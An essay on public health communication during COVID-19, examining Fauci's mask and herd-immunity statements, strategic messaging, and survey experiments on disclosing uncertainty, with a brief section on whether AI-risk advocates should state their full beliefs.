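In January the evidence was poor. A virus's reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports that the committee heard a first estimate of 1.4 to 2.5. That range was wide. Starting from 100 patients, the sixth round of infection would have about 750 new patients at 1.4 and about 24,400 at 2.5.

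Nobody knew how deadly the virus was. Using data up to 22 January, *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* (2020) put the risk of death among hospital patients at 14%, with an uncertainty range of 3.9% to 32%. The risk among everyone infected would be lower by an unknown amount, because that group included mild cases doctors had not yet found.

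WHO's committee could also only declare an emergency or not declare one. Several members thought it too early to do so, partly because the choice was "binary". The committee had no way to announce an intermediate risk, such as a one-in-three chance of disaster.

Past experience also gave officials reason to stay calm. Messonnier recalled that reports of unknown diseases appeared periodically and often came to nothing or turned out to be something familiar. Sandman (2020), in *COVID-19 Risk Communication Q&A*, suspects that health officials remembered bird flu and swine flu and did not want critics to accuse them of alarmism again. Officials also feared panic, which can empty shops, sink markets and turn people against a minority.

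Sandman thinks officials feared the wrong thing. The public believed the reassurances and did not prepare, and when lockdowns came, people complied better than modellers had expected. He is judging with hindsight, but part of his complaint holds even given what officials knew in February. Their data were poor, so they should have said "we don't know" instead of predicting that cases would soon be close to zero.

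### Was it a failure of prediction?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in April 2020 that critics were attacking the press and the experts for the wrong thing, because the pandemic was hard to predict and the best forecasters had missed it. American share prices reached a record high on 12 February. On 20 February the "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, gave only a 3% chance that there would be 200,000 or more cases a month later, but there were.

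Alexander thinks people's mistake was to ignore a modest probability. He once surveyed an internet forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Regular members, many of whom had paid for it, put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in it said 15%. Only the members thought such a chance was worth the money. He thinks most people treated the virus as the comparison group treated cryonics, hearing "probably not" and doing nothing. In his view, a journalist who thought there was a 10% chance of global catastrophe should have put the 10% in the headline.

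A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the harm the precaution would prevent, exceeds its cost. A 10% chance justifies spending up to 10% of the harm prevented, and a 3% chance up to 3%. Phoning a school to ask about its plans is easily worth it at either probability. Alexander also says that a 10% or 20% chance would have justified quarantines and social distancing, but those measures were expensive enough to need this calculation, and he does not do it.

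Alexander's claim that prediction had not failed is more doubtful. The pseudonymous *A failure of prediction?* replies that forecasts below 5% were needlessly bad, even given what people knew in early February. The writer gave the virus only about a 20% chance of disappearing as SARS had. Some insiders also made confident forecasts that came true. On 28 January Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, emailed colleagues that "this is going to be bad", according to the New York Times story in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *He Could Have Seen What Was Coming*. Messonnier's "when" was also a forecast. Alexander supposes that the amateurs who raised the alarm early gave the same odds as everyone else and reasoned better from them, but he has no record of the odds they gave.

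He also named his successes in April, after the outcome was known, though to his credit he includes awkward cases. Piper wrote in the same February article that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic". Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who urged Americans in February to prepare, had raised a similar alarm over Ebola in 2014, citing a CDC projection of a million cases within months, but there were only about 30,000. Other alarms were wrong in detail. Polson (2020), a blogger, revisited a widely publicized thread and found that its predictions were too low for the spread and too high for the strain on hospitals.

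Alexander does not count Ebola against Tufekci, because her point was that it might become a catastrophe, and warnings like hers may have helped to stop it. That is fair for one warning, but if every warning were excused this way, nobody who raised an alarm could ever be wrong. People who give warnings can avoid this problem by stating a probability each time and counting how many of the dangers occur. If someone gives ten separate dangers a 10% chance each, about one should happen. If none happened out of fifty, the warnings were too strong.

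People who warn about AI can seldom build such a record, because they mostly warn about a single event. They can still say how likely they think it is and which precautions that probability would justify. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% can make a good case for emergency plans and better testing without persuading anyone that catastrophe is likely. A measure with major downsides, such as halting development, needs its own calculation that weighs the reduction in risk against the benefits lost.

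## Mask advice and herd immunity figures chosen for their effect

Most officials who played down the virus in February 2020 seem to have believed what they said. Critics later made a more serious charge against Anthony Fauci, that he had told Americans things he did not believe in order to influence their behavior. They cited his early advice against masks and the figures he gave in late 2020 for herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for an epidemic to shrink.

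Strategic messaging means choosing what to say for its effect on behaviour rather than to report what one believes. Its extreme form is the noble lie, a falsehood told to the public for its supposed good. Harvard Kennedy School's teaching case *A "Noble Lie?"* (2025) asks whether the mask advice was one. The evidence on that question is mixed. Fauci himself said that opinion polls had influenced the herd immunity figure he gave.

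### From "no reason" to "masks work"

Fauci publicly doubted the value of masks from the start. On 31 January 2020 he told NBC that store-bought masks do not keep the virus out. Two days later he told CNN that a mask might be better than nothing but was far from full protection. On 19 February he told USA Today that Americans had "absolutely no reason whatsoever" to wear one. Greenberg (2020) collected these remarks for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *As Trump criticizes, a look back at Fauci’s early coronavirus statements*.

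Other officials cited the shortage. On 29 February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted that people should stop buying masks because they did not protect the general public, and that health workers who could not get them would be at risk. These claims are hard to reconcile. A well-fitted mask protects a trained nurse treating a coughing patient more than a mask protects a shopper, but that does not mean the shopper gets no protection.

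On 8 March 2020, Fauci told the television programme 60 Minutes that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". He said a mask might block a droplet but would not protect people as well as they thought, and that they would keep touching their faces to adjust it. He added that he had nothing against people wearing one. When the interviewer mentioned shortages, he replied that this was the point. On 27 March he told a San Francisco station that "you don't need to wear a mask" really meant that health workers and the sick should get them first. If there were plenty, he said, the public could get some protection too. *Marco Rubio says Anthony Fauci lied about masks. Fauci didn’t* (Greenberg, 2020) covers both interviews.

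On 3 April CDC reversed its advice and asked everyone to cover their faces in public. President Trump announced the change and said recent studies had found that people without symptoms were spreading the virus more than experts had realized. CDC recommended cloth coverings and still wanted the public to leave medical masks to hospitals.

In June Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet why experts had given the earlier advice. According to The Hill's *Fauci*, he said that public health experts had worried about a shortage of N95 and surgical masks and had wanted health workers to have them. He also said that "masks work". On 1 July he conceded to National Public Radio that the mixed message had been "well meant" but "detrimental", according to Michigan Public's *Fauci* (2020). Later that month he gave the Washington Post a second reason for the advice, that officials had not realized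 how much people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

### Deception or honest revision

Fauci's explanations are the best evidence that he deceived people. In June he said that officials had advised against masks because hospitals needed them, which is a reason to ration masks, not evidence that they do little. Anyone who remembered his earlier statement that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask" could fairly conclude that he had known masks were useful when he said it. Marco Rubio, then a senator, tweeted in December 2020 that Fauci had lied.

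The best evidence that Fauci believed his early mask advice is a private email. On 5 February Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, asked him whether she should take a mask to the airport. He advised against it, saying that masks were for infected people, to stop them from infecting others, and that the kind sold in drugstores would not really keep the virus out. Reason's *Anthony Fauci May Not Have 'Lied' About Face Masks* points out that the email matches what he was saying in public, although critics circulated it as proof that he had lied. He had no obvious motive to mislead a former colleague who was asking about her own safety. However, the email can't settle what he believed in March, because he wrote it a month before the 60 Minutes interview and based his advice partly on her going somewhere with very little risk.

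The email also shows how Fauci could have changed his advice without changing his mind about masks. If masks mainly stop infected people from infecting others, then only people who feel ill need them, unless many infected people feel fine, in which case everyone does. Fauci had told reporters on 28 January that people without symptoms had never driven an outbreak of a respiratory virus. Fact-checkers who defend him, including Greenberg and SciCheck (in its video *The Facts About Fauci and Masks*), say that officials changed the advice when they learned that people without symptoms were spreading this one.

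Reason doubts this account, because doctors had been publishing warnings for two months. On 30 January, a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine raised the possibility of symptomless spread. Another letter, on 13 February, estimated that 31% of infected people had no symptoms, and on 21 February a third described a woman without symptoms who seemed to have infected four others. There was also older evidence on masks. In a 2013 experiment with live flu virus and a dummy head, surgical masks cut exposure about sixfold on average, although the worst barely helped.

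Fauci's defense is partly right. The early reports were evidence that some people without symptoms passed on the virus, but not that they caused much of the epidemic, and he told the Post that officials had missed the "extent" of this spread. Still, the reports were a reason to say "we don't know yet", and he had said there was no reason to wear a mask.

Reason concludes that Fauci sincerely doubted masks at first and sincerely recommended them later, but gave a misleading account of why he had changed. That fits the record better than either "he lied" or "the science changed". A randomized trial in Denmark later gave his early doubts some support. It found no statistically significant protection for people advised to wear masks, though it could not rule out a modest benefit and did not test whether masks protect others. The shortage probably made officials sound surer than they were, and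 Fauci's June explanation then made the advice look more calculated than the email suggests it was. He gave a fuller answer in August 2024, in Science Friday's *Dr. Fauci On A Life Of Medical Research And Public Service*. He cited the unknown amount of symptomless spread, as well as the shortage and the lack of data on masks outside hospitals, both of which he could have mentioned in March 2020.

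### The herd immunity figures

An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. R0 is the usual symbol for the reproduction number, which assumes that nobody is immune yet. If a share p of the population is immune, that share of the would-be infections fails, and each case infects only R0 × (1 − p) people. Setting this equal to one gives the herd immunity threshold:

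threshold = 1 − 1/R0

The herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0, which gives 60% at an R0 of 2.5, 80% at 5, and 90% at 10. The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity is complete. With a vaccine that blocks 95% of infections, reaching an 80% threshold would require vaccinating about 84% of people.

PLOS's *Are We Hurtling or Hurdling Towards Herd Immunity for COVID-19?* puts the early R0 of COVID-19 at 2 to 2.5 and that of measles at up to 18. Early in the pandemic Fauci, like most experts, tended to say that 60% to 70% of people would have to be immune for herd immunity. Around late November 2020 he began saying 70% to 75%. On 15 December, according to Governing (2020), he said that 75% to 85% would have to get vaccinated. The formula for the herd immunity threshold shows how contagious the virus would have to be for each figure to be right.

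| When | Fauci's figure | R0 that it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% | 2.5–3.3 |
| From about late November 2020 | 70–75% | 3.3–4 |
| Mid-December 2020 | 75–85% | 4–6.7 |

Donald McNeil of the New York Times asked Fauci about the changes, and the newspaper published his answer on 24 December. Fauci said he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. The Volokh Conspiracy's *And We Should Trust You Now, Dr. Fauci, Because …?* quotes him as saying that he gave 70% to 75% when polls showed only about half of Americans were willing to take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought he could "nudge this up a bit" and went to 80% and 85%. He believed the true range was about 70% to 90%, but said he would not give 90% in public because it might discourage people.

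Fauci started raising his herd immunity figure in November, before scientists found more contagious variants at about the end of the year. PLOS defends him by citing those variants, which could have justified a higher figure because a higher R0 raises the threshold. But he did not mention them when he defended the figure.

Fauci's number was reasonable, since nobody knew R0 well enough to rule out anything between 70% and 90%, but the way he chose it within that range was a problem. Friedman, in *Fauci, Lying, Greyhound Racing, and Trump*, objects that a poll about vaccines is no evidence about the threshold. An official can use a poll to judge whether the country is likely to reach a target, but not to estimate how contagious the virus is. People who heard "70 to 75 percent" thought it was an estimate of what would stop the epidemic, and did not know that it also depended on how much bad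 news Fauci thought they could take.

On 27 December Dana Bash of CNN asked Fauci why he had not been straight with Americans. He answered that these were "pure estimates" and that moving from 75% to 85% was not a big leap (CNN, 2020). But that move implies a rise in R0 from 4 to 6.7. He said he had started from measles, which begins to break out when vaccination falls below 90%, and had gone a little lower, to 85%, because COVID-19 is less contagious. This reasoning gives only an upper limit, since a disease with a threshold of 60% is also less contagious than measles.

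Bash then asked whether the polls had influenced him. He said it was "a bit of that", because he wanted to encourage people to get vaccinated, and called the figure a "guesstimate". KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* reported that he had based his numbers on measles and not on polling, omitting his concession to Bash. The following spring he stopped giving a target. The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity* quotes him as saying that people "were getting confused" and thought infections would not fall until the country reached some "mystical" level.

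### The argument for shading the truth

Mask advice in March 2020 illustrates the serious case for strategic messaging. Hospitals were running short of masks, and any one household was safer with a supply at home. If officials had announced that masks worked, the public might have bought up the stock and left nurses without any. On this view, a little overstatement was acceptable because it kept hospitals staffed.

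The case for choosing a message for its effect assumes that it will change behaviour in the right direction, and nobody has shown that these messages did. The national stockpile had run out by early April anyway, and Adams told people to stop buying masks because they were already buying them. It is also unclear whether the herd immunity figure encouraged or discouraged vaccination. Fauci feared that a high threshold would discourage people, but someone who hears that 70% is enough may decide that enough others will get vaccinated.

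The mask advice should be judged against the best honest message officials could have given, rather than against silence. They could have said that masks probably help somewhat, that hospitals were running out, and that people should leave medical masks to nurses and cover their own faces with cloth. The CDC said nearly this on 3 April. The evidence for cloth was thin, but a 2013 study had found that homemade masks blocked some microbes, about a third as well as surgical masks did. No one knows whether enough people would have followed this advice in March.

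Strategic messaging also has to stay hidden to work, and in both cases it became public within months. Critics spotted the contradiction in Adams's tweet at the time. Advice that officials give because of a shortage is especially hard to keep up, because they have to reverse it publicly once the shortage eases, and people then ask why. Fauci himself disclosed the strategy behind his herd immunity figure to a newspaper about a month after he began raising it.

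The last assumption is that any loss of trust will do less harm than the better behaviour does good. Suppose a slanted message raises compliance with one piece of advice from 60% to 65%, but there is an even chance that people find out, in which case compliance with every later piece of advice falls by five points. The expected loss is 2.5 points for each later piece of advice, so two of them cancel the gain. These numbers are invented, but in a pandemic that lasted three years, officials needed the public to follow far more than two further pieces of advice. A single warning about a danger that will be over in a week is a better candidate for strategic messaging than anything said in March 2020.

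Nobody has measured what these two episodes cost. Trust in health officials fell during the pandemic, but for many reasons at once.

### What hesitant Germans said had put them off

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 763 German residents who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. The survey ran between December 2022 and February 2023 and asked them directly whether official communication had changed their minds. The paper, co-authored by Harvey Fineberg, who had led the review of WHO's response to swine flu, opens with Fauci's herd immunity figures as a case of officials who set out to persuade rather than to inform.

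Of the participants, 34.7% said that statements from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, 53.5% said their view had not changed, and 11.8% said they had become more open. Those who had become more sceptical most often complained that official claims had not matched later events, and that they kept seeing vaccinated people fall ill after hearing that the vaccine was 90% effective. Among participants who felt that information had been missing, the most common request was for numbers on side effects.

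These answers are weak evidence that poor communication caused the scepticism. People often do not know why they changed their minds, and someone who distrusts vaccines for other reasons may blame politicians. The survey also had no comparison group that had heard clearer messages. Wegwarth and colleagues write that nearly all of the newly sceptical "attributed their skepticism to incomprehensible communication", but the survey asked only whether they found the communication incomprehensible. Of the newly sceptical, 91% did, compared with 77% of those whose views had not changed. Because everyone in the sample was hesitant to begin with, the results do not show how officials' messages affected the rest of the public.

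The survey also found no clear sign that fuller information made a message seem more trustworthy, which is awkward for advocates of candour. Participants ranked four descriptions of the vaccine by how trustworthy they seemed. One gave both benefits and harms as plain counts per thousand people, and 28.3% put it first. Another said only that the vaccine was 90% effective, and 29.0% put that first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even among those who most wanted numbers on side effects, about a third chose the message that left side effects out. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that people trusted the wording they had heard most often. That may be right, but the survey can't confirm it, and experiments that assign messages at random are a better test.

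### Whether people worried about AI should say all they believe

People who fear that AI could kill everyone have had a version of this argument since at least 2023. They disagree about whether it is acceptable for someone who privately thinks that AI companies should stop to campaign for something milder without disclosing that view, though hardly anyone on either side defends outright lies.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran an AI safety company called Conjecture, attacked this habit in an October 2023 essay. They had often met people who reasoned that a halt was impossible and that asking for one would make them look extreme, so they should support only what was feasible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. They added that because of this silence, people kept telling them they were a minority even among those who worry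 about AI, when many of the others privately agreed with them. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant named OliviaJ agrees that hidden beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but after moving to Washington had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government.

One reader replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't misstate their preference. Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, doubted that the accused held the belief, since many of them thought that policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%.

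Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligent AI, thinks bluntness also works better. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which his allies would say only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official there replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. Soares also cites the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public.

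Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought that asking for annual reports to prevent human extinction looked "fishy", and that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to protect big companies from competition. He accepts that the veto fits both views. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the main objector, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians had become more receptive mostly because AI had improved. Another commenter feared that a badly designed halt could make things worse, and compared people who simply say "stop" to Iranian leftists who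 wanted the Shah gone but did not get to choose what replaced him.

The dispute is sharpest for people who work at AI companies. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau want employees who privately favour a ban on human-level AI to say so openly. One person who replied declined, partly because they thought a ban had little chance of passing and partly because they did not think the technical problem was that hopeless. The first reason is tactical and the second is a disagreement, but an outsider can't tell which one explains an employee's silence.

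Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, ran into this difficulty in 2026. He accused the AI company Anthropic of playing down the danger of AI. Scott Alexander had pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that the company should be judged by its average statement, weighted by how visible the company makes it, rather than by its most alarming one. That is a good standard, and it applies equally to Fauci, whose caveats on 60 Minutes few people remember. But Bensinger had also taken the philosopher Will MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI. Shlegeris told him that MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5% and considered that far too high. Bensinger thanked him for the correction.

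The minimum-wage comparison offers a workable way to tell tactics from dishonesty. An advocate who tells a senator "I would prefer a halt, but this bill would help" is being open about their view. But if they believe the chance of catastrophe is 25% and say 5% because the senator might stop listening, they are doing what Fauci did with herd immunity. Advocates who understate the risk now would also have trouble raising their figure later, because they would have to explain why it had changed.

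## Experiments on admitting uncertainty and changing advice

Fauci would not give his highest estimate of the herd immunity threshold in public because he feared that it would discourage people. Many officials have the same fear about admitting doubts, drawbacks and changes of mind. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tested whether this fear is justified, and the pandemic prompted many new survey experiments. Admitting uncertainty usually did the speaker little harm, and it helped when bad news followed. But openness about a known drawback put some people off. In 2026, a team showed that an agency can also do harm by expressing doubts that the evidence does not support.

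### A vaccine that turned out to be 40% effective

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an official's estimate proves too high. They recruited 328 British adults in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, and asked them to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine on the news.

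One group read a confident announcement from an official, who said that the vaccine was "60% effective", had a very good chance of working for them, and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other group read an official's statement that the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew about it yet. This second official still called it the best available option, but said only that it would "hopefully" bring infections down and that restrictions might end.

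Participants then rated their trust in the official and their willingness to take the vaccine, both on five-point scales. Next they imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and finding that it put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%. They answered the same questions again.

Right after the announcement, the two groups gave almost identical answers. After the news of 40%, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had read the confident version. Batteux and colleagues report a difference of d = 0.34 for both measures, where d is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random person who had read the range would lose less trust than a random person who had read "60%", compared with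 50% if there were no effect.

The published statistics also allow a rough estimate of how much the range reduced the loss of trust. If the groups were equal in size, their falls in trust differed by about 45% of the average fall. Trust therefore fell by about 1.23 times the average in the confident group and 0.77 times the average in the group that read the range, or 37% less. The same calculation for willingness gives 42% less.

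The effect on willingness to take the vaccine, which health agencies care about most, was less clear than the effect on trust. After the bad news, the group that had read the range was slightly more willing (d = 0.20), but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

The experiment also doesn't show that admitting uncertainty has no downside. Batteux and colleagues expected the hedged announcement to do worse at first, but they didn't find this. With only 328 people, however, they could have missed an initial loss of willingness of about d = 0.2, which is as large as the advantage they found at the end.

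The hedging official's range of 50% to 70% was also wrong, because the actual figure was 40%, so accuracy does not explain why the range helped. It may have helped because people had heard that the data were limited, or because 40% is closer to the bottom of the range than to the confident official's 60%. The confident official had also made a promise about lifting restrictions, and some participants may have been punishing that. Batteux and colleagues changed all of these things at once and say that they cannot separate their effects.

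Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2023), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, ran a larger and cleaner test on 2,165 British adults in December 2020. One group read only that a vaccine was 90% effective. A second group also read a likely range of 83% to 97%, and a third read the range and an explanation of why nobody could be exact. Parallel groups read instead that 2 people in 10,000 would have serious side effects, with or without a range of 1 to 6. Later in the survey, participants read that the true figure was at the bad end of the range, at 83% effective or 6 in 10,000 with serious side effects.

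Adding a range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine at first. The only drawback was that people who read the range and the explanation for side effects rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned side effects that might appear later. After the disappointing news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen only "90%". The results for safety were in the same direction but not quite statistically significant.

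Stedtnitz and colleagues think the range worked by lowering expectations. Among people who had seen only the 90% figure, 84% said the vaccine had turned out less effective than they expected, compared with 61% of those who had also seen the range. That supports the explanation. But if 83% disappointed people less when they had seen the range, they should also have rated the vaccine as more effective, and they mostly did not.

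### Admitting a known drawback

It is harder for officials to admit something they already know is bad than to give a range, which leaves open whether the news will be good or bad. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested such admissions in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, using representative samples of more than 13,000 Danes and Americans in total. Some participants read vague reassurance about a hypothetical vaccine, for example that it was "sufficiently effective" and had "acceptable" side effects. Others read specific favourable facts or specific unfavourable ones, such as that the vaccine was less effective than a flu vaccine.

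Unfavourable facts about the vaccine made people less willing to accept it, but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In a review of the experiment, Stedtnitz and colleagues say the unfavourable facts reduced acceptance barely more than the vague text did. An official who chose the vague text would therefore have lost trust and gained very little acceptance.

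The fall in acceptance may not count against openness, since people who learn that a product is worse than they thought should want it less. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and argues that officials can still answer it by explaining why the vaccine is worth taking anyway. That is harder with someone who suspects a cover-up. Still, if a vaccine is worth taking despite its drawbacks, some of the people put off by openness will fall ill as a result. Petersen and colleagues are betting that trust will save more lives later, in the next round of vaccination or the next epidemic, which a survey experiment can't test.

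Evidence on epidemic forecasts is less favourable to openness about uncertainty. *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasizing the uncertainty in projections reduced trust in science in some contexts, and playing it down could raise support for science-based policies in the short term. But when the projections later changed, this gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. An official who plays down uncertainty may therefore gain support immediately and lose it only if the forecast changes, possibly after the official has moved to another job.

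Researchers at Cambridge found that how much officials disclose may matter less than either side of this argument assumes. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, ran two online experiments in which plain information about benefits and side effects had only a limited effect on people's intentions. The Cambridge group then compared whole messages, giving 2,928 adults one of three texts in April 2021, before Britain offered the vaccine to most people under 50. One text, adapted from the National Health Service's website, encouraged people to get vaccinated. The other two put benefits next to risks, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and addressed likely misunderstandings in advance.

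Readers found the balanced texts about as trustworthy as the persuasive one. In a second experiment, on nuclear power plants, they found the balanced text more trustworthy. In both experiments, readers who started out neutral or opposed trusted the balanced texts more. Persuasive writing may mostly appeal to people who already agree with it, so it may be a poor choice for a campaign meant to convince others.

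When researchers ask people directly how officials should talk to them, opinions differ. In July 2020, Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues showed 2,011 German residents four reports on the course of the pandemic and asked which kind they wanted from government and health experts (*Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, 2020).

| Report | Share who put it first |
|---|---|
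| Uncertainty in both words and numbers | 32.3% |
| Explicit denial of any uncertainty | 24.9% |
| Uncertainty in words only | 21.6% |
| No mention of uncertainty | 21.1% |

About 54% of respondents preferred a report that acknowledged uncertainty, either in words alone or in words and numbers. Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that a majority preferred open communication, which is true only if these two groups are combined. Nearly half preferred a report that denied uncertainty or left it out. The survey also suggests that openness might appeal most to critics of the government. Of the respondents who thought the restrictions were exaggerated, 39.4% said the report most open about uncertainty would best motivate them to comply, compared with 33.6% of those who thought the restrictions appropriate.

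These are stated preferences from respondents who could compare all four reports. People watching the news hear only one and may not notice what it leaves out. The preferences also conflict with the later survey of Germans who were hesitant about vaccines, in which Wegwarth and colleagues found that people trusted a bare "90% effective" as much as full counts of benefits and harms. The surveys asked different people different questions, more than two years apart. Together they do not show whether the public generally wants to hear more about uncertainty or less.

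### When the advice itself changes

Based on their experience, Sandman and Lanard had recommended forewarning, or telling people in advance that advice may change, since 2004. The first experiments on changes of message during COVID-19 tested whether such changes have the negative effects that forewarning is meant to prevent. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these experiments, from 2020. Rafkin and colleagues reminded some Americans of statements in which President Trump had played down the virus, while others read neutral sentences, such as one saying that the virus had affected American life. Everyone then read statements in which Trump acknowledged the danger.

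People who had seen the earlier statements found the government less credible. After seeing the CDC's projected death toll, they also moved their own estimates towards it by less than the other group did. So a president's change of tone seems to have damaged the credibility of figures from another part of the government. Gretton and colleagues point out that participants may have reacted to the original statements playing down the virus, which clashed with what they knew about it, rather than to the change. The result might also apply only to Trump.

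For their own experiments, Gretton and colleagues wrote about "public health officials" and "scientists" and kept the competing texts as similar as they could. Each participant read four short passages, on masks, asymptomatic spread, distancing, and spread by children. One version stressed that the message had stayed the same, and the other that it had changed. On masks, for example, participants read either that officials had advised wearing them "months ago" and still did, or that officials had advised against them "months ago" and now recommended them. By late 2020, an American official could have defended either statement, depending on how many months "months ago" meant.

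An experiment in October 2020 tested the effect of reading about changes in advice on 300 people in Canada and the United States. Those who read about changes rated the expertise of public health authorities 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. They also rated the authorities 0.31 points less trustworthy, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Willingness to be vaccinated did not change, but more than 80% already planned to get the vaccine, which left little room for change. Among Canadians, readiness to download a contact-tracing app fell from 3.16 to 2.41 on a five-point scale. Among Americans it barely changed.

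An experiment in November and December 2020 tested forewarning on 1,399 Americans. Some participants first read a 98-word message explaining that scientists start from the best evidence available and may later find better evidence. It asked them to imagine being a public health authority who would have to change their advice to keep it based on the best science. The table gives the average ratings for expertise and trustworthiness, out of seven, and for willingness to be vaccinated, out of five.

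| | No forewarning, advice steady | No forewarning, advice changed | Forewarning, advice steady | Forewarning, advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Willingness to be vaccinated | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Reading about changes in advice lowered all three ratings among people who had not been forewarned, but not among those who had. Forewarning closed the gap in perceived expertise by raising officials' rating by 0.18 points when their advice had changed, but also by lowering it by 0.29 points when their advice had stayed the same.

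Whether forewarning is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely the advice is to change. On these averages, it is worthwhile for an official who wants to seem expert only if the chance of a change is above 0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 0.18), or about 62%. The threshold is about 40% for trustworthiness and about 7% for willingness to be vaccinated. These thresholds are rough because some of the underlying differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the first months of a new disease, advice is almost certain to change, so forewarning is probably worthwhile on all three measures. It is probably not worthwhile for an agency that gives the same advice every year, such as advice about seat belts.

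By December 2020, nearly every participant must already have known that officials had reversed their advice on masks, but the forewarning still helped. That is encouraging for an agency that failed to warn people beforehand. However, the explanation came from researchers, who had no reputation at stake. It might have sounded like an excuse if it had come from the agency that had changed its mind. Gretton and colleagues suggest having one person give the forewarning and another announce the new advice.

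Officials who appeared never to have changed their advice and gave no forewarning received the highest ratings for expertise and trustworthiness, an uncomfortable result for anyone who recommends candour. Sandman and Lanard warned against presenting new advice as if it had always been the advice. The tactic works well in an experiment because nobody there brings up the old statements, but Ammari found that people on Twitter kept them as evidence.

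Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, tested a full reversal of health advice on 596 Americans in November 2020. They chose a subject few people feel strongly about, whether to sanitize a mobile phone every day. Everyone first read that officials did not recommend it. Half also read that this was because a study had found no benefit, but that the study had tested only landline phones. Everyone then read that new research on mobile phones had found fewer illnesses among people who cleaned them, and that officials now recommended it.

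The effect of reading about the weak evidence depended on whether people were already likely to clean their phones. Among those who had said beforehand that they were unlikely to, 66.8% of those who read about the weak evidence said they would probably follow the new advice, compared with 55% of those who did not. Among the quarter who were already likely to clean their phones, the effect seemed to be reversed, with 82.1% compared with 93.4%. This second difference was not quite statistically significant, but the difference in effect between the two groups was. Overall, about 71% of those who read about the weak evidence said they would probably follow the final advice, compared with 65% of the rest.

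It is unclear why the keener people reacted badly. They may have concluded that officials who had based advice about mobile phones on a study of landlines were not worth listening to. If so, they were reacting more to an embarrassing mistake than to uncertainty, and officials who admitted to an ordinary lack of data might not provoke the same reaction.

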